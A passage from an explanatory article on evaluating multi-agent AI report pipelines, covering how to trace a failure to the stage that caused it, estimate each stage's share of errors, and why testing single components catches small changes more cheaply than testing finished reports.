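To forecast from such a result, the firm also needs to know how often the fault occurs naturally. If a stage produced this kind of false record in 2% of runs, a 48.5-point drop in those runs would lower overall accuracy by about one point. The planted faults should also resemble the stage's real mistakes, so a researcher that usually confuses two years needs a different test from one that invents figures.

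### Tracing a failure to its stage

When a report is wrong, the firm wants to know which stage to fix. A good definition of the cause is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. This isn't always the first mistake in the record, because a later stage may have repaired that one or never used the faulty output.

Language models have often failed to identify such mistakes from the record alone. In 2025, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* introduced Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in which people had marked the responsible agent and step. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures don't reflect current ability. More recent studies use models for this work, as Wang and colleagues did with Claude.

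Failures are much easier to trace when the correct answers for the intermediate steps are known. Santos could find the first wrong decision in all 219 failed runs of the main experiment because a program had supplied the right answer for each decision. The results also suggested where to divide the work. A single agent often chose the wrong country, while the five-agent version mostly failed at the final decision.

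Without such answers for every case, the firm can correct one stage's output by hand and rerun the later stages. It should also rerun those stages without the correction, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt. Suppose 60 reports are wrong. If 40 come out right after the firm corrects the researcher's tables, and 15 come out right without the correction, the tables account for about 25 of the failures. If the firm repeats the experiment on the analyst's output, it may count some of the same failures again, because some reports can be fixed at either stage.

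### Why component tests are still worth running

Component tests rule out many bad options before anyone tests combinations. In the AgentDojo experiment, 443 of the 600 pairs dropped out because the original harness or one of the updates was already unsafe, or because an update made the agent less useful. Most of those problems could be found without testing the pair. The 22 failures that appeared only in combination came from the remaining 157 pairs.

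Tests of single components can also reveal small changes that are hard to detect in the results of the whole pipeline. Suppose an update raises one stage's failure rate from 2% to 4%, while the other three stages each fail independently 5% of the time. The failure rate for whole reports rises only from 16.0% to 17.7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the firm would need about 1,140 tests of the stage before the update and as many after it. To detect the change in finished reports, it would need about 7,500 reports each time. Since every report passes through four stages, testing finished reports takes about 26 times as many stage runs.
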